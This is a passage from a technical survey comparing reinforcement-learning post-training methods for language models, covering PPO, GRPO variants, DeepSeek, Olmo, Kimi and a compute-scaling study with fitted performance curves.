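Plain PPO made the model worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. PPO-ptx, which adds a pretraining term to the objective, reduced all of these declines and hardly changed the labellers' preferences. The PPO-ptx model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained worse on the other tasks.

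Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term in repairing the losses on SQuAD and DROP. Some values of the pretraining coefficient repaired these losses with little reduction in reward. Raising the KL coefficient reduced reward much more and never fully repaired them, and using GPT-3 as the reference policy gave similar results. One likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts, which are a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Few later reports compare the two remedies directly.

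Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model, developed as Meta collected new human comparisons and improved its reward models. Up to the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, which, like RAFT, trains the model on the best of several answers. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated these samples, and Meta trained the smaller models on that model's answers. After the fourth version, Meta ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced.

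Llama 2's PPO stage used a clipping range of 0.2 and batches of 512 responses split into eight minibatches, as InstructGPT did. The KL coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. InstructGPT used 0.02, but the coefficients are not directly comparable because Meta also rescaled the rewards. Runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations. At about 330 seconds per iteration, the largest model needed between 18 and 37 hours.

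Meta chose between candidate models mainly by reward-model score and then checked major versions with human judges. The chat model's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when scored by GPT-4 than when scored by Meta's own reward models, although the latest version won more than 60 per cent of the GPT-4 comparisons. The improvement from one version to the next came from new data, better reward models and changes to sampling, as well as the choice of algorithm.

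### DeepSeek's changes to GRPO

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that DeepSeek, Olmo, Kimi and MiniMax all train their recent open models without a critic, which saves the resources needed to train one.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that uses GRPO for reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment. Reasoning and agent tasks have rule-based rewards. For general tasks, a language model that writes assessments, called a generative reward model, grades each answer against a rubric for that prompt. DeepSeek combined the tasks in one stage to stop the model from forgetting earlier skills.

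The report corrects GRPO's KL term on theoretical grounds. The usual term penalises the wrong direction of the divergence, and it also ignores that the old policy wrote the responses. DeepSeek multiplies the term by the probability ratio, which gives

$$\rho_t\,(u-\log u-1),\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}.$$

The product $\rho_t u$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which does not depend on the policy being trained, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The remaining terms give

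$$\rho_t\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

This is the gradient from using the log ratio as a reward for the same token, corrected for the sample having come from the old policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.1, while both the old and the current policy give it 0.001. The original term multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by $1-100=-99$, and the corrected term multiplies it by $\log 0.01=-4.6$. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such large weights.

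The correction is exact for the divergence at each token, given the text before it. Shah and colleagues point out that an unbiased gradient for whole responses would need the ratio of the complete response, which is much noisier. Their own runs were also stable with the uncorrected term in the loss, so the derivation does not prove that this term caused DeepSeek's instability. DeepSeek reports that the best penalty strength depends on the domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

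Another change drops a response with a negative advantage if the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_\theta)$ over its tokens exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Because that average is minus the logarithm of GSPO's length-normalised ratio, the rule works like a lower clipping limit of $e^{-\delta}$ on that ratio, on top of the usual per-token clipping. DeepSeek takes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from the software that generated the response, so the test also detects differences between that software and the training software. Qi and colleagues' small experiment supports this choice, because DPPO collapsed when they measured distance from recomputed probabilities instead.

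Two further changes keep the probability ratio meaningful. DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. The generating and training software can choose different subnetworks for the same text, so DeepSeek records the choice made during generation and repeats it in training. When sampling excludes unlikely tokens, DeepSeek also records the list of permitted tokens and reuses it in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls repeating the subnetwork choice crucial for stability and says that dropping divergent responses helped in some otherwise unstable runs, but gives no measurements alongside either claim.

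According to the model card for its later V4 series, DeepSeek trains separate experts for each domain with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. It then merges them by on-policy distillation, in which one model writes responses and learns to match the experts on them. DeepSeek still uses GRPO, but no longer has to balance every kind of reward in one final run.

### Olmo 3 and Kimi K2.5

*Olmo 3* (2025) uses DPO on preference pairs, then a version of GRPO on verifiable rewards in a separate stage. This version raises the upper clipping limit and gives every token equal weight, as DAPO does, and omits the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. It also caps the weight that corrects for differences between the generating and training software.

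Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses one algorithm for both verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. Generative reward models score the open-ended answers for qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail, with several rubrics to make any one of them harder to exploit. For each token, the algorithm maximises

$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,a,b)\,\big(r-\bar r\big)-\tau(\log\rho_t)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the responses to the same prompt, $a$ and $b$ are the clipping limits, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

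This rule removes the reward's gradient whenever the ratio leaves the range, whatever the sign of the advantage, as does the symmetric clipping in Döring and colleagues' convergence proof. If a token with a positive advantage has become much less likely, only the squared penalty pushes its probability back up. The penalty measures distance from the previous policy, not from a fixed reference.

The Kimi report says this clipping was essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. It presents this as an observation, and its description of the algorithm includes no runs without clipping.

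| Model | Preferences or open-ended tasks | Verifiable tasks | Support for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | PPO and PPO-ptx | No separate stage | Human comparisons, and a test of PPO-ptx against a stronger KL penalty |
| Llama 2 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | No separate stage | Human and model judgements of successive versions |
| *Olmo 3* | DPO | Modified GRPO | Changes taken from published work |
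| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | GRPO | GRPO, in the same stage | A derivation for the KL term, and observations of stability |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Its own group-based method | The same method | An observation of stability |

InstructGPT and Llama 2 are the only models in the table whose developers describe running PPO against a reward model trained on human comparisons. DeepSeek and Kimi use rubric-based rewards for a similar purpose, but a language model that applies written criteria can make different errors from a model trained to predict people's choices.

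### A scaling study with 400,000 GPU-hours

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the controlled comparisons missing from developers' reports. Its experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for a single run. Most runs trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. The study therefore tests reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than RLHF.

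Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They then fitted a curve to the pass rate $R$ as a function of compute $C$:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_\infty-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^b}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the initial pass rate, $R_\infty$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that yields half the total gain, and $b$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the final recipe, ScaleRL, the fitted ceiling was 0.61, with $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$ GPU-hours and $b=1.92$. By this formula, the run reaches 90 per cent of the total gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97 per cent after 16,000.

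The curve lets researchers compare methods that learn at different speeds, since a method can lead early and still have a lower ceiling. For example, doubling the maximum response length slowed early progress but raised the fitted ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645. Enlarging the batch from 768 to 2,048 had the same effect. A much larger mixture-of-experts model reached 0.71.

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part at a time in a version of GRPO that used DAPO's clipping limits and no KL penalty. They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. The two sets of tests gave different answers:

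| Choice | Effect when added to the starting algorithm | Effect when removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO loss in place of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower progress |
| 32-bit precision in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
| Ignoring prompts whose responses all earn the same reward | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Averaging the loss by prompt instead of by response | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
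| Normalising advantages over the batch instead of the group | Similar results | Similar ceiling |

The ceilings in the second set all lay within 0.02 of one another, which is the margin of error Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs. Replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss lowered $b$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ stayed the same, reaching 90 per cent of the total gain would take about 16 per cent more compute.

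Stability may explain why the same choice matters in one test and not in the other. The starting algorithm broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 per cent of responses were hitting the length limit. A change that delays such a breakdown can look like one that raises the maximum performance. The early fits also rest on only roughly 17 measurements in a run of 4,000 hours, because Khatri and colleagues discarded the first 1,500 hours.

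The paper is also inconsistent about PipelineRL, a set-up in which the machines generating responses receive new parameters as soon as an update finishes, even in the middle of a response. The main text says PipelineRL reaches a similar ceiling to the usual alternation between generation and training, only faster, but an appendix says it changes the ceiling. The leave-one-out runs support the main text.

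Khatri and colleagues tested the curve's predictions by fitting it to the first half of a run and extrapolating to the end. The predictions were accurate, but little improvement remained to be predicted. With the parameters they report for the 100,000-hour run, the model had made about 93 per cent of the total gain the curve predicts by 50,000 hours and 98 per cent by the end, so the pass rate could rise by at most 0.03 over the second half. The choice of curve still mattered, because a power law fitted to the same first half predicted a pass rate of 1, whereas the run levelled off near 0.65.

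The choice of loss also affected how much tuning was needed. DAPO's performance ceiling rose and then fell as the upper clipping limit increased. CISPO performed about equally well with upper limits of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO was also insensitive to its clipping limits once they were the right order of magnitude, but several GSPO runs diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the eight-billion-parameter model but not for the larger one.

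CISPO was stable here but collapsed in Qi and colleagues' tests and in Mao and colleagues' largest run. Other parts of ScaleRL may have prevented a collapse, particularly 32-bit precision, which reduces the difference between the probabilities that the generating and training software compute. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The method does not transfer easily to RLHF. The fitted curve never falls, unlike the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A curve fitted to the learned reward could predict that reward accurately and still fail to show when answers begin to get worse.

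### Weighing a working recipe

Large runs can expose failures that small ones miss, such as GSPO's instability on the larger model and the mismatch between expert choices in DeepSeek's models. Developers also have more reason to avoid methods that fail when they spend more on post-training. InstructGPT's training with PPO-ptx used about 1.6 per cent as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, while DeepSeek puts its post-training budget for V3.2 at more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost.

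A good final model is weak evidence for any one part of its training recipe, because the data, the rewards, the base model and the algorithm usually change together. Khatri and colleagues similarly complain that the reports on Magistral, Kimi k1.5 and MiniMax-01 give details of their methods without extensive experiments showing that those methods beat the alternatives. Repeating a full-scale run with different random seeds would also be very expensive, and even Khatri and colleagues repeated only one configuration, three times.

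Widespread use of a method isn't independent confirmation. Khatri and colleagues included DAPO's clipping in their starting algorithm partly because many others had adopted it. If several teams copy a setting because it is popular, their success shows only that good results are possible with it.

Developers also have little reason to publish what failed. DeepSeek's R1 report is a partial exception. It describes two abandoned attempts and why they were dropped, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes. Companies with closed models disclose much less. OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1, according to Khatri and colleagues. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* compares open work on scaling reinforcement learning to open mixture-of-experts models, whose implementations lag far behind those inside the top laboratories. The published recipes may therefore not represent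 the best current practice.

### Where the recipes still disagree

| Part | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | *Olmo 3* | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the advantage | Subtracts the group mean | Subtracts the group mean | Subtracts the group mean | Also divides by the batch's standard deviation |
| Averaging of the loss | By response | By token | By token | By prompt |
| Tokens with a large change in probability | PPO's clipping, plus removal of some bad responses | Clipping with a raised upper limit | No reward gradient outside the range | Capped weight, no token removed |

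All the recipes compare responses to the same prompt, and all except ScaleRL avoid dividing by a standard deviation. DeepSeek's formula still averages by response, which preserves the length bias that Dr. GRPO was meant to remove. The recipes differ most in how they treat tokens outside the range, as the table's last row shows. Kimi's developers consider it essential to discard these tokens, but ScaleRL works well without discarding any.

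The penalties also differ. DeepSeek uses a corrected KL penalty against a reference policy, Kimi penalises distance from the previous policy, and ScaleRL has no penalty.

There is no consensus on how many responses to sample per prompt. Khatri and colleagues varied the number from 8 to 32 while holding the total batch size constant and found little effect. *IsoCompute Playbook*, which also varied the number of prompts per batch and the number of updates, found that the best number of responses per prompt rises with the compute budget and then levels off. The number of responses may therefore matter at some compute budgets even if it makes little difference at others.

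The move away from critics is incomplete. Khatri and colleagues report that VAPO, a PPO variant that trains its critic before the policy and adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the response, outperformed GRPO and DAPO on long reasoning tasks. ByteDance later used VAPO's recipe to train large models in its Seed series. ScaleRL's tests included no method with a critic, so they don't show whether a well-trained critic would raise the performance ceiling.
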